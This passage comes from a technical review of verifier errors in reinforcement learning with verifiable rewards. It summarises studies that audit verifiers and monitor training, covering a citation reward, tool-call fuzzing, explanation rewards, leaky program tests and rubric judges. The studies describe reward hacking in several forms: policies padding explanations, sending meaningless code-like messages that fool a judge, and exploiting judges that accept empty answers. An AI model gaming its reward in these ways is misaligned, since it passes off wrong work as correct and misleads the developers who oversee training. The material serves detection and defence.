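| Base | 4.30 | 6.66 |
| Base, with a larger penalty for citing an unretrieved document | 0 | 0 |
| Base, with a large set of extra penalties | 1.69 | 3.37 |

The base reward already penalized citing an unretrieved document, but this was one of seven warning signs with a combined weight of 0.55, so it lowered the reward by only about 0.08. A rollout could gain more than that from the new citation. Adding a separate penalty of 1.2 stopped every attack in the test.

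The last row is surprising, because that reward contains the same penalty of 1.2 and several others. In one case, the original rollout had lost 0.8 for citing a document that was not on the benchmark's list of evidence. The edit removed that citation, and the penalty went with it. The margins were:

- base reward: +0.814
- with the penalty of 1.2: 0.814 − 1.2 = −0.386
- with the full set of penalties: −0.386 + 0.8 = +0.414

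An extra penalty can make an attack outscore the original rollout again if the original incurs the penalty and the attack avoids it. If the attack never removes a penalty, adding penalties can only lower its margin over the original. Developers should test flawed rollouts as well as correct ones, since a perfect original has no penalties for an attack to remove.

A result of zero successes also needs a margin of error. If n independent cases produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is

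1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 13.9% for 20 cases, 3.0% for 100 and 0.5% for the 593 questions that Liu, Cui and colleagues used. It applies only to cases drawn in the same way as the test cases, so it may not hold for a policy's outputs later in training.

Liu, Cui and colleagues then trained one policy with the base reward and one with the larger penalty. The second policy's citation precision was 2.02 percentage points higher on average over three question sets. But only 18 of its 58,368 training rollouts incurred the penalty. Those 18 rollouts fell into seven groups, and in two of the groups GRPO cancelled the penalty because every rollout had it.

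The policy trained with the base reward never cited an unretrieved document in 3,840 test rollouts. The audit had found a real fault in the reward, but this policy had not learned to exploit it. Each reward was used in only one training run, so the small improvement in citations could also be due to chance.

### Comparing a lenient and a strict verifier

The first three tests need labelled outputs. Ray reduces the labelling by running a lenient verifier and a strict one on the same outputs and looking for disagreements, which software engineers call differential testing. The outputs come from a fuzzer, a program that generates many flawed inputs. If the lenient verifier accepts an output that the strict one rejects, the output may be an exploit.

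A person still has to read the disagreements, because either verifier may be wrong. If the strict purchasing verifier accepts only orders from supplier S-04, it will wrongly reject a correct order from another approved supplier, while the lenient one will accept it. An error that both verifiers share causes no disagreement. If neither checks the quantity, both will accept the order for 4 units.

Ray lists eleven common faults in verifiers:

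| Output | Faults |
|---|---|
| Mathematical answers | Takes the first number anywhere in the response; accepts an answer without the required marker; ignores contradictory final answers; allows too large a numerical error |
| Tool calls in JSON | Checks only that the required keys are present; ignores extra keys; misses duplicate keys; picks out a JSON object from surrounding text |
| Code | Runs only the visible tests; accepts printed text instead of a returned value; sets no time limit |

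A developer could easily overlook duplicate keys. An agent might write `{"quantity": 40, "quantity": 4}`. Python's standard JSON parser keeps the last value, but other software may keep the first. If the verifier keeps the first and the ordering system keeps the last, the verifier could check an order for 40 units while the ordering system places one for 4.

Ray built a faulty verifier for each kind of output and then added the missing checks one at a time. For tool calls, the fuzzer generated 500 wrong calls for simple tasks such as scheduling an event or sending an email.

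| Checks in the verifier | Wrong calls accepted | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Required keys are present | 437 | 0.874 |
| + correct tool name | 374 | 0.748 |
| + correct argument values | 187 | 0.374 |
| + no extra keys | 124 | 0.248 |
| + no duplicate keys | 62 | 0.124 |
| + the output is exactly one JSON object | 0 | 0 |

Checking argument values gave the largest improvement, as one would expect from the order for 4 units. But the sizes of the improvements probably reflect how Ray generated the calls. He lists eight kinds of mistake, and an even split of 500 calls would give about 62 of each. Every improvement in the table is close to 62 or three times 62. The table therefore seems to show how many kinds of mistake each check catches, and a real policy may make some kinds far more often than others.

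The order in which a developer adds checks also affects how useful each one appears. In the code test, hidden tests brought the false-positive rate to zero, so the two checks that Ray added afterwards could not lower it further. If those two had been added first, they might have caught some of the same errors.

These experiments are limited because the tasks are very simple, Ray planted the faults himself, and his strict verifier is only a proxy for the truth. The method is most useful for finding specific faults to fix, and its percentages are weak evidence of how a verifier would perform on real rollouts.

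### Searching for wrong outputs that score highly

In the last test, a search program or a model uses the reward to look for exploits. Ray's search picked outputs from a fixed pool of templates and received only the verifier's scores. With the faulty tool-call verifier, it found a wrong output that earned the reward within two queries in 98 of 100 trials, and within four queries in all 100. It never found one with the strict verifier.

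Ray also ran a very simple form of reinforcement learning over the templates. With the faulty verifier, the average reward for tool calls reached 1.000, but the strict verifier accepted 17.8% of the outputs. The exploits were easy to find because Ray had filled the pool with templates that matched the planted faults. A language model writing its own outputs might need many more attempts to find them, but it also makes many more during training.

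The measured failure rate depends strongly on how many attempts the search makes, so it means little unless the developer also reports that number. In the citation tests, Liu, Cui and colleagues also used a standard keyword search to propose replacement documents. The attack succeeded against the base reward 4.38% of the time with one candidate for each question, and 13.74% of the time when they tried 16 candidates and kept the highest-scoring one.

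For the purchasing task, a developer could generate thousands of orders with wrong quantities, parts, dates and prices, score them and read the ones with the highest rewards. A capable model can search more widely, as Rajan's attacker did with code patches. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models that could not see the verifier's code tried to earn the reward on 1,860 command-line tasks without doing the work. A language model judge, with some human auditing, confirmed exploits on 22% of the tasks. Some tasks had several exploits, so fixing one may leave others open.

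Training is a long search for high-scoring outputs, so it can find exploits that nobody thought to test for. Froger and colleagues found this when they used an early version of their phone verifier as a reward. On tasks that required only a final answer, the agent learned to send messages of increasingly complicated code-like text. The messages contained no useful information, but they led the language model judge to accept them. Altering a correct answer in a few expected ways would have been very unlikely to produce such a message. Froger and colleagues added a check on message style, and the exploit did not return in their later experiments.

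### Deriving the task and the verifier from one specification

Tests find disagreements between a task and its verifier after somebody has written both. Rana and Ivanov try to prevent these disagreements instead. They point out that developers usually write the instruction, the starting environment, the reference solution and the verifier separately. If a developer changes the deadline in the instruction from Friday to Thursday but forgets to update the verifier, the reward no longer matches the task.

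Their method, Anchor, generates all four from one specification. An expert describes the work, and an engineer turns the description into a program that defines the decisions to make, the rules to follow and the quantity to optimise. A solver then either rejects the task as impossible or finds a solution and proves that no better one exists. Other programs use the result to write the instruction, fill the database, carry out the solution and build the verifier.

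In one of the resulting tasks, four customers need 32 office panels within six to eight days, and the warehouse has 27. The panels sell for $442.85 each, and the company requires a profit margin of at least 28.7% on newly supplied units. Four offers are available:

| Price per panel | Delivery | Smallest order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $278.72 | 6 days | 11 | Meets the rules, with a margin of 37% |
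| $380.63 | 3 days | 3 | The margin is only about 14% |
| $143.53 | 18 days | 18 | Too late |
| $253.30 | 12 days | 9 | Too late |

The solver's plan is to buy 11 panels from the first supplier for $3,065.92. An agent might prefer to buy only the five missing panels from the second supplier for $1,903.15, but that would break the margin rule. The instruction and the verifier both use 28.7% because they come from the same specification.

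Rana and Ivanov check the generated tasks in four ways. Two are the do-nothing test and the replay of the known solution. In the third, a language model reads all the parts of a task and flags contradictions, though they don't report how many it found. The fourth looks for attempts that appear to meet every constraint at a lower cost than the proven minimum, which would mean that either the specification or the verifier is wrong. None of the 16,159 attempts by agents did this, but the check cannot detect a wrong plan that costs as much as the true optimum or more.

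They also guard against false prices like the one in the purchasing test. An agent can edit the price on an order, so the verifier calculates spending from the suppliers' offers and separately rejects any order whose price does not match the offer.

A single specification cannot prevent every error. Rana and Ivanov acknowledge that it may leave out a business rule, that the generated instruction may express a rule unclearly, and that the business software may have default settings that the specification ignores. Suppose a company requires two quotations for any order above $3,000, but nobody tells the engineer. The instruction, solution and verifier will all omit the rule, and the tasks will still pass the do-nothing and replay tests.

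Only someone who knows the work is likely to notice such an omission. Rana and Ivanov had ten practitioners spend about 20 hours in interviews and another 20 reviewing early tasks. The method also requires a task whose result appears in the final records, which rules out work such as negotiating with a supplier.

### What a stricter verifier costs

Developers usually fix a false positive by making the verifier stricter, which can lead it to reject correct work. Ray illustrates this by running two existing mathematics checkers on the same 100 outputs, 40 of them correct by his definition:

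| Checker | Outputs accepted | Outputs it could parse | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 50 | 90 | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Stricter checker built on SymPy | 40 | 76 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 |

With the stricter checker, the acceptance rate fell from 0.500 to 0.400, and coverage, the share of outputs the checker could parse, fell from 0.900 to 0.760. All ten newly rejected outputs contained the correct value in ordinary prose, but the table lists them as wrong because Ray required a marked final answer. By that standard, the stricter checker rejected no additional correct answers. If the task's designer would accept an answer in prose, it rejected 10 of 50 correct answers, a false-negative rate of 20%.

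A low acceptance rate can also make a verifier look better than it is. Ray ran jsonschema, a common tool for checking JSON against a schema, on 80 wrong tool calls. It accepted none because it could not parse any of them, so the test did not measure whether it could recognise a well-formed but wrong call. Developers should therefore count parsing failures separately from other rejections and include correct outputs in every test.

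Other strict verifiers clearly reject acceptable work. With the large set of penalties in the citation study, only 74.45% of rule-abiding rollouts went unpenalised, mainly because the set treated the benchmark's list of evidence as complete. Froger and colleagues' phone verifier fails an agent that sends the right message through a different messaging app from the one in the stored solution. They assume the instructions leave no such choice, but if a training set had vaguer instructions, the verifier would penalise valid alternatives.

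Whether a stricter verifier is better depends on the kind of error. Suppose a lenient purchasing verifier accepts 25% of wrong orders and rejects no correct ones, while a strict one accepts 5% of wrong orders and rejects 35% of correct ones. If these errors are random, the lenient verifier gives the stronger training signal, with a J of 0.75 compared with 0.60. If the policy can learn to exploit the lenient verifier's errors, the strict one is probably safer. In the arithmetic experiments, wrong rejections mostly slowed training, while predictable wrong acceptances could make it collapse.

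Checking the right thing can sometimes let a verifier accept fewer wrong attempts without rejecting more correct ones. Froger and colleagues' full verifier made fewer errors of both kinds than the language model alone. Abrich's rules about duplicates rejected none of 13 earlier agent runs that the original verifier had accepted, but 12 of those runs made exactly the same changes as the reference solution. To measure how often a stricter rule rejects correct solutions, a developer needs correct solutions that differ from the reference, such as orders from every approved supplier that can meet the terms.

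## Can a test before training predict which rewards will be exploited?

Tests before training have predicted which tasks would reward wrong work and what kind of shortcut a policy would learn, but not how much worse the policy would become. Developers need such predictions because a fault in a verifier does no harm if the policy never exploits it, as in the citation experiment. A verifier's overall error rate is not enough to make them, since Egashira and colleagues saw training collapse with a verifier that made few errors at the start. In 2026, two studies audited verifiers, trained models against them and compared the results.

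### Explanations with a known true reward

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose the task of explaining authorisation decisions because a program could calculate the true reward of every rollout. Many companies use software that allows or blocks an agent's tool calls according to an ordered list of rules. Here, each request had ten features, such as the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the message contained credentials. Each feature had only a few possible values, so a program could work out the decision for all 124,416 possible requests.

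The model receives the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A good explanation cites exactly the features that settled the decision. Suppose the only applicable rule blocks emails that send credentials to a public domain. The tool, the credentials and the destination then settle the decision, and the software blocks the request whatever the user's role or history.

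The true reward combines precision P, the share of cited features that matter, with recall R, the share of the features that matter that the explanation cites:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It also deducts points for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites eight features, including the three that matter, has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.55. One that cites two of the three and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, for an F1 of 0.80. A verifier that measures only recall gives the first explanation 1 and the second 0.67, so it ranks the worse one higher.

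### Selection error and signed gap

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise a verifier with two numbers. Selection error is the probability that the verifier gives the higher score to the worse of two outputs whose true rewards differ, with ties counting one half. The signed gap is the average of the verifier's score minus the true reward. They call a verifier optimistic if this gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

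For the two explanations above, four verifiers would give these results:

| Verifier | Eight features cited | Two features cited | Selection error | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall only | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1 | +0.16 |
| Stated decision only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 | +0.33 |
| Exact score minus 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.30 |

The last verifier's scores are all off by the same 0.3, which does no harm in GRPO because subtracting the group's mean removes it. Its selection error is zero because it always ranks the better explanation higher.

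Arunkumar and colleagues made seven kinds of degraded verifier by spoiling one part of the exact one:

- outcome-only checks the stated decision and ignores the reasons;
- sufficiency checks how far the cited features guarantee the decision;
- recall-only ignores irrelevant citations;
- noise randomly changes whether each feature counts as cited;
- coarse categories treat related features as the same;
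- outdated rules leave out one of the rules;
- a language model judge, instead of a program, identifies the cited features.

The test ran the verifiers on texts with controlled citations, written for 60 requests. Some texts cited the right reasons. Others cited half of them, every feature, only irrelevant features or no reasons, or gave the wrong decision. The outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance. The sufficiency verifier had an error of 0.208 because it cannot detect padding. An explanation that cites every feature always guarantees the decision, so it passes.

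Selection error can be low even when a verifier is often wrong. Leaving out one important rule changed 10.1% of decisions but produced a selection error of only 0.042.

### Four patterns in training

Arunkumar and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with each verifier for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every rollout without affecting training. The model had already learned from worked examples, and its true reward started at 0.731 on rule sets kept out of training. The table gives its true reward at the end and the number of steps that gave no training signal because all the rollouts earned the same score. Paired figures come from two runs. The selection errors differ slightly from those above because they come from a second audit, which used the training rules.

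| Verifier | Selection error | Signed gap | Final true reward | Steps without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall-only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome-only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Noise, 30% | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
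| Outdated rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Coarse categories | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Language model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

The sufficiency and recall-only verifiers led to reward hacking. In the first sufficiency run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 on the held-out rule sets while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with features that didn't matter. They cited 6.0 features on average at the start and 7.5 at the end, although they became slightly shorter. One of the last explanations cited eight features, of which three mattered, and got full marks from the sufficiency verifier but 0.55 from the exact verifier.

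With the outcome-only verifier, the model had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps, because the prompt contains the decision and almost every rollout stated it correctly and earned 1. Its true reward stayed near its starting value. Noise had a third effect, which Arunkumar and colleagues call dilution. Training continued at every step, but the model improved less as noise increased, and at 15% noise and above it got worse.

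The other verifiers did little or no harm. The outdated rules gave scores far below the truth but mostly ranked explanations correctly. The judge's result was more surprising. Its average score at the start of training was 0.884, when the true reward was 0.731, and the researchers had informally predicted hacking. But on the audit's texts its signed gap was slightly negative and its selection error was low, and the model trained with it ended level with the one trained with the exact verifier. The judge's average score was therefore too high on the policy's first explanations and slightly too low on the test texts, so the sign of the gap depends partly on which outputs a developer tests.

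### Can the audit predict the size of the damage?

Arunkumar and colleagues measure damage as the true reward lost compared with training on the exact verifier. They fitted it with the formula

damage ≈ β × s × u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps that had a signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or 0.21, and the measured damage was 0.20. For the outcome-only run it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.16.

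The larger coefficient suggests that optimistic verifiers do more harm per step with a signal, but not necessarily more in total. The recall-only verifier and the 15% noise had almost the same selection error, yet the noise did slightly more total damage (0.19 and 0.22 in its two runs, compared with 0.18 for the recall-only verifier). Half of the steps in the recall-only run had no signal, which limited the damage.

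The fit was also retrospective, because the researchers ran the second audit after the original runs had finished and took u from the complete runs. They argue that a short pilot could estimate u instead.

They then repeated the experiment with different software, two models and several training set-ups, and recorded most of their predictions beforehand. The four patterns appeared again in both sets of runs that covered every verifier. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all ten of its new runs, by more than two standard errors above zero in seven of them. Optimistic verifiers again had the larger coefficient. In one set of runs, the damage was 0.122 from the recall-only verifier and only 0.018 from the 15% noise, a much clearer contrast than in the original experiment.

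The size of the damage did not replicate. The sufficiency verifier caused average damage of 0.218 in the original experiment, but between 0.017 and 0.096 in the new runs. For the first replication, the formula predicted damage of 0.311 from the sufficiency verifier and 0.389 from the outcome-only one, but the researchers measured 0.084 and 0.033. They ruled out the number of trained parameters and two differences in numerical precision, but did not find the cause. The starting model mattered in one case. The sufficiency verifier's damage to Phi-3.5-mini was only 0.017 after brief preparation on worked examples and 0.087 after longer preparation, perhaps because the model had to be good enough at the task before it could learn the shortcut.

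The audit gave similar results on 14 sets of real access rules, with a selection error of 0.488 for outcome-only and 0.165 for sufficiency. But the model could already explain most of those decisions, training had little signal, and none of the verifiers did measurable damage. The study used models with at most 4 billion parameters, and the original experiment ran several verifiers only once.

### What selection error adds to the error rate

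Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as a positive answer to the finding that error rates don't predict damage. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects, however, it contains no new information. Take one correct and one wrong output at random, and let a be the false-positive rate and b the false-negative rate. The verifier prefers the wrong output with probability ab and ties with probability a(1 − b) + b(1 − a). Counting ties as one half gives

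selection error = (a + b) / 2 = (1 − J) / 2

where J is 1 minus both error rates, as before. The arithmetic verifier that accepted any answer containing "reason step by" had a J of at least 0.85 on the untrained model's outputs. Its selection error was therefore at most 0.075, lower than that of the harmless judge, and yet the model trained with it collapsed.

Selection error adds more information when scores can take many values, as in a composite reward. A wrong rollout can then outscore a better one without either getting full marks. The test's result also depends on which outputs the developer compares. The explanation audit worked partly because it included padded texts, and padding was the shortcut the policy later learned. Without those texts, the audit would have made the sufficiency verifier look much safer.

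### Leaky tests for short programs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring errors. MBPP is a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and a later project, MBPP+, provides about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 of the problems for 400 steps, five times with the original tests as the reward and five times with the extra tests instead, keeping everything else the same.

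For the audit before training, Zhang had the untrained model write 16 solutions to each problem and ran the original and extra tests on them. A problem's leakiness is the share of solutions passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If ten solutions pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra tests, the leakiness is 0.4.

Zhang then calculated the same share for the programs that earned a reward during training with the original tests. Across problems, its rank correlation with leakiness was 0.80, where 1 would mean that both measures put the problems in the same order. The correlation was 0.81 and 0.70 for two other small models. Adjusting for differences in difficulty only lowered the first figure to 0.79, so they did not explain the result. On the 77 problems the audit had marked leaky, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on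 the rest.

These correlations compare the same measurement before and during training. They are high because the model kept making similar mistakes on the same problems. If training had taught it a new exploit that worked on every problem, the correlations would probably have been much lower. The audit is good at finding problems whose tests already accept wrong programs, and Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 problems would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded programs. The audit is less reliable for exploits that the untrained model never produces.

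The leaks inflated the training reward but had little effect on ability. Models trained with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than those trained with the extra tests. On held-out problems, which Zhang always scored with the extra tests, the models trained with the original tests were 0.20 points behind. The 95% upper confidence limit on that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. Both groups improved on the untrained model.

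Wrong programs account for only part of the inflation. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36.4% to 60.5%. Most of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty or the programs ran too slowly. For example, one problem is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. A faulty reference solution produced the expected values for the extra tests, so the expected value for "Aaa" is 0, although the right answer is 1.

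Zhang argues that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was about 15% both early in training and at the end. The untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs. On the problem with the largest persistent leak, the 55 programs that Zhang confirmed as wrong were all different, so the model had not converged on one trick. The share of failures also did not grow in 800-step runs with the two other models, though one of those runs could easily have missed a moderate increase.

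### Why the two studies differ on harm

In the explanation task, training with an optimistic verifier produced a clearly worse policy than training on the exact reward, but in the programming task a leaky verifier made almost no difference. Neither study directly tested why, but their designs suggest several reasons for the different results.

Padding works on every request, so each update that encourages it also affects the policy's explanations of other decisions. By contrast, a wrong program that passes three weak tests is usually useless on the next problem. In the multiplication experiment, too, a wrong answer that the verifier accepted on every question spread much further than wrong answers accepted on only one question each.

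The sufficiency verifier can also score a padded explanation above a more accurate one that leaves out a relevant feature. The programming tests give a wrong program at most the same reward as a correct one that passes. When both pass in the same group, they receive the same advantage, so training favours neither. It favours wrong programs only if the tests reject the correct ones or the policy doesn't write any. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests, so the whole positive update went to programs that were probably wrong.

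The comparison in the programming study is also less precise, because its extra tests have errors, while the explanation study compares each verifier with an exact one. If about half of the disagreements between the two sets of tests involve acceptable programs, the two rewards differ in quality by less than 8.37 points, and there is less harm to detect.

Zhang's result may not hold for larger models or longer tasks. Even in this experiment, models trained with the original tests ended 1.60 points behind on the held-out problems the audit marked as leaky. But that comparison was not planned, and another model showed a difference of 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

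### What an audit should report

A developer deciding which fault to fix first needs to know how often the policy will collect reward from it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, call this a fault's exposure:

exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts that contain the pattern × share of those that the verifier accepts

Suppose the audit of a purchasing verifier finds three kinds of wrong order, and each training step has 256 rollouts:

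| Wrong order | Share of the policy's rollouts | Share accepted | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of 4 | 2% | 95% | 4.9 |
| Wrong part | 5% | 30% | 3.8 |
| Duplicate order | 0.1% | 100% | 0.3 |

The verifier accepts every duplicate, and the policy's most common error is ordering the wrong part, but ordering a quantity of 4 would earn the most rewards at the start of training.

Lyu and colleagues tested this prediction by training a small model on mathematics with language model judges as the only reward. The judges sometimes accepted empty answers such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The policy learned to exploit one of these patterns in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted shortcut may be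 the only rewarded answer in its group. An audit should therefore report results for hard and easy tasks separately.

The method has two limits. The untrained model produced such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its fine-tuning examples. Exposure also predicted only which pattern the policy would exploit first. In several runs, that pattern later became less common than another that the judge accepted more often.

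Besides exposure, the audit should report whether each kind of wrong order scores above, below or the same as a correct one, and on how many tasks this happens. A fault that lets a wrong order outscore a correct one on every task is more urgent than one that produces a tie on a single task. A short pilot can also measure how often all the rollouts in a group get the same score, which would have revealed the problem with the outcome-only verifier. The signed gap is also worth reporting if the developer describes the outputs used to calculate it.

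A developer still can't predict from an audit of the verifier alone when exploitation will become dominant, because the timing also depends on the training settings. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming tasks with known loopholes. A policy that hacked more often before training sometimes took longer to reach the point where half of its rollouts were hacks. Changing the order of the tasks, the number of rollouts per task or the learning rate changed how long this took, even when the starting policy was the same.

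Deng and colleagues therefore built a simulator that learns from a few training runs requiring less compute. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median onset of hacking across repeated runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under new settings, with a relative error of 11.3%. Estimating the onset from five real runs under the new settings gave an error of 23.5%. The simulator needs a detector that recognises the hacks in the earlier runs, so it cannot predict the onset of an exploit that nobody has identified.

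## How can exploitation be noticed and corrected during training?

A developer generally can't tell from the prompts, rollouts, rewards and updates recorded during training whether the verifier accepts wrong work. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for verifiers that only accept or reject. To notice exploitation, a developer needs information about correctness that the reward doesn't contain, such as a stricter verifier's scores or a person's judgement of a few rollouts.

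### Two worlds with the same rewards

Suppose the purchasing verifier's list of approved suppliers includes S-04 and S-07. If the list is up to date, an order from either supplier is correct. If S-07 has lost its approval and nobody has updated the list, orders from S-07 are wrong. The verifier accepts orders from both suppliers either way.

Suppose we train the same policy in each world, with the same random choices. The policy sees the same first prompt and writes the same order, the verifier gives the same reward, and the algorithm makes the same update. The second step then starts from the same policy, and so on, so every reward, probability and gradient matches until the end of the run. An alarm that uses only this record goes off in both worlds or in neither, so it either raises a false alarm in the first world or misses the wrong orders in the second.

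Knowing that some accepted orders are wrong doesn't solve the problem. In a third world, S-04 has lost its approval and S-07 has kept it, and training again produces the same record. Shifting the policy from S-07 to S-04 removes errors in the second world but removes correct work in the third. Moya and colleagues conclude that no method using only the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without reducing correct work.

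Training commonly penalizes the policy for drifting away from a reference model. If K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, the share of rollouts that are accepted errors can change by at most √(K/2). With K = 0.02, that is 10 percentage points in either direction. The penalty limits the size of the change but doesn't determine whether accepted errors become rarer or more common.

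The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every possible world, but a monitor can still succeed on a particular task. Anyone who reads the request for 40 units knows that an order for 4 is wrong, and a monitor can likewise compare the order with the request.

Correctness can also rise early in training and fall later. Moya and colleagues simulated simple policies that chose from fixed lists of responses. When 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

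### Auditing a sample of accepted rollouts

An audit determines whether an accepted rollout is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to change the training update. They estimate two directions for moving the policy's parameters: g, which raises the probability of acceptance, and h, which raises the probability of accepted errors. They then add a step against h to the ordinary update.

Moving against h might also reduce acceptance, because the two directions can overlap. The method, projected audit correction, therefore removes the overlap and moves against

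v = h − (g·h / g·g) g

This leaves acceptance rising at about the same rate, so any probability that the correction takes from wrong accepted rollouts goes to correct ones. If the developer audits only a share ρ of accepted rollouts, each error found counts 1/ρ times, or four times when a quarter are audited. This weighting gives the right update direction on average but makes individual updates noisier.

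The researchers tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. Each prompt gave a rule for replacing each of six digits with a pair of digits, so a correct answer had 12 digits, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. The table gives averages over five training runs of 320 rollouts each.

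| Training | Accepted (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 69.5 | 30.5 |
| GRPO | 99.4 | 2.2 |
| GRPO with correction, all accepted rollouts audited | 98.9 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with correction, half audited | 99.1 | 93.9 |
| GRPO with correction, a quarter audited | 99.5 | 95.2 |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted rollouts took about 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for auditing all of them. Auditing half gave a lower result than auditing a quarter, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Removing the overlap mainly improved speed. With full auditing, the projected correction reached 85.0% on a separate set of prompts after five rounds, compared with 65.6% for the plain version. The plain version ended slightly higher, at 98.4% on the test prompts.

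These results depend on a perfect auditor, in this case a program that knew the right answer. An auditor who consulted the same outdated supplier list would repeat the verifier's mistake. Every accepted rollout must also be eligible for audit. In a simulation that audited a fixed set of responses, errors stayed common when the set covered few of them. The starting model already solved 30.5% of the tasks, so there was plenty of correct work for the correction to favour. An agent new to long tasks may produce much less. Checking 12 digits also takes almost no effort, while checking a real purchase may require a person to read the order and the supplier's terms.

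### A separate curve for each check

A cheaper precaution is to plot the score for each check beside the total. The purchasing reward used earlier gives 0.1 for format, 0.1 for schema, 0.2 for constraints, 0.1 for execution and 0.5 for the outcome. A run might produce these averages:

| Step | Format | Schema | Constraint | Execution | Outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
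| 100 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

The total more than doubles, but the outcome score doesn't improve. If every correct order also runs without an error, correct orders have fallen from a third to about a tenth of those that run.

A flat outcome curve early in training may be harmless, because a policy often learns the required form first. It is more worrying if the curve stays flat after the other scores have levelled off. By then the other checks give nearly every rollout the same score, which GRPO cancels out, so most groups probably contain no success to reinforce. Counting the groups in which no rollout passes the outcome check would confirm this.

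These curves come entirely from the training record, so they can't reveal errors in the outcome check itself. In the digit task, a developer would have seen acceptance climb to 99.4% and had no reason to worry.

### A stricter verifier outside the reward

A second verifier can reveal such errors if it scores the same rollouts without affecting the reward. It can be slow or expensive to run because it only has to score occasional samples. For the purchasing task, it might compare the whole ordering system before and after the rollout. A growing gap between the two verifiers' scores is a reason to examine the rollouts on which they disagree. The stricter verifier may be the one that is wrong, as it often was in the study of leaky programming tests.

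Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied this method to rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model marks as met or unmet. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, and its reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The weaker verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the stronger one was GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models marked the same answers, but its marks did not affect training.

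Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of criteria newly marked as met by the verifier that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker verifier, this exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The exploitation rates are much higher than the verifiers' ordinary error rates, probably because the exploitation rates include only verdicts that have just changed in the policy's favour.

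On HealthBench, an external medical test, the model trained with the weaker verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, although its training reward showed no such decline. The model trained with the stronger verifier kept improving until the end of training.

The researchers also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the verifier gave credit for something the answer had left unsaid, and in 29.4% it accepted something related to the criterion but not what it required. The weaker verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but in almost the same proportions. A developer could therefore expect a better verifier to make the same kinds of mistake less often, and might prevent some of them by splitting compound criteria.

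### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger verifier cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the untrained model's answers with those of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without the rubric.

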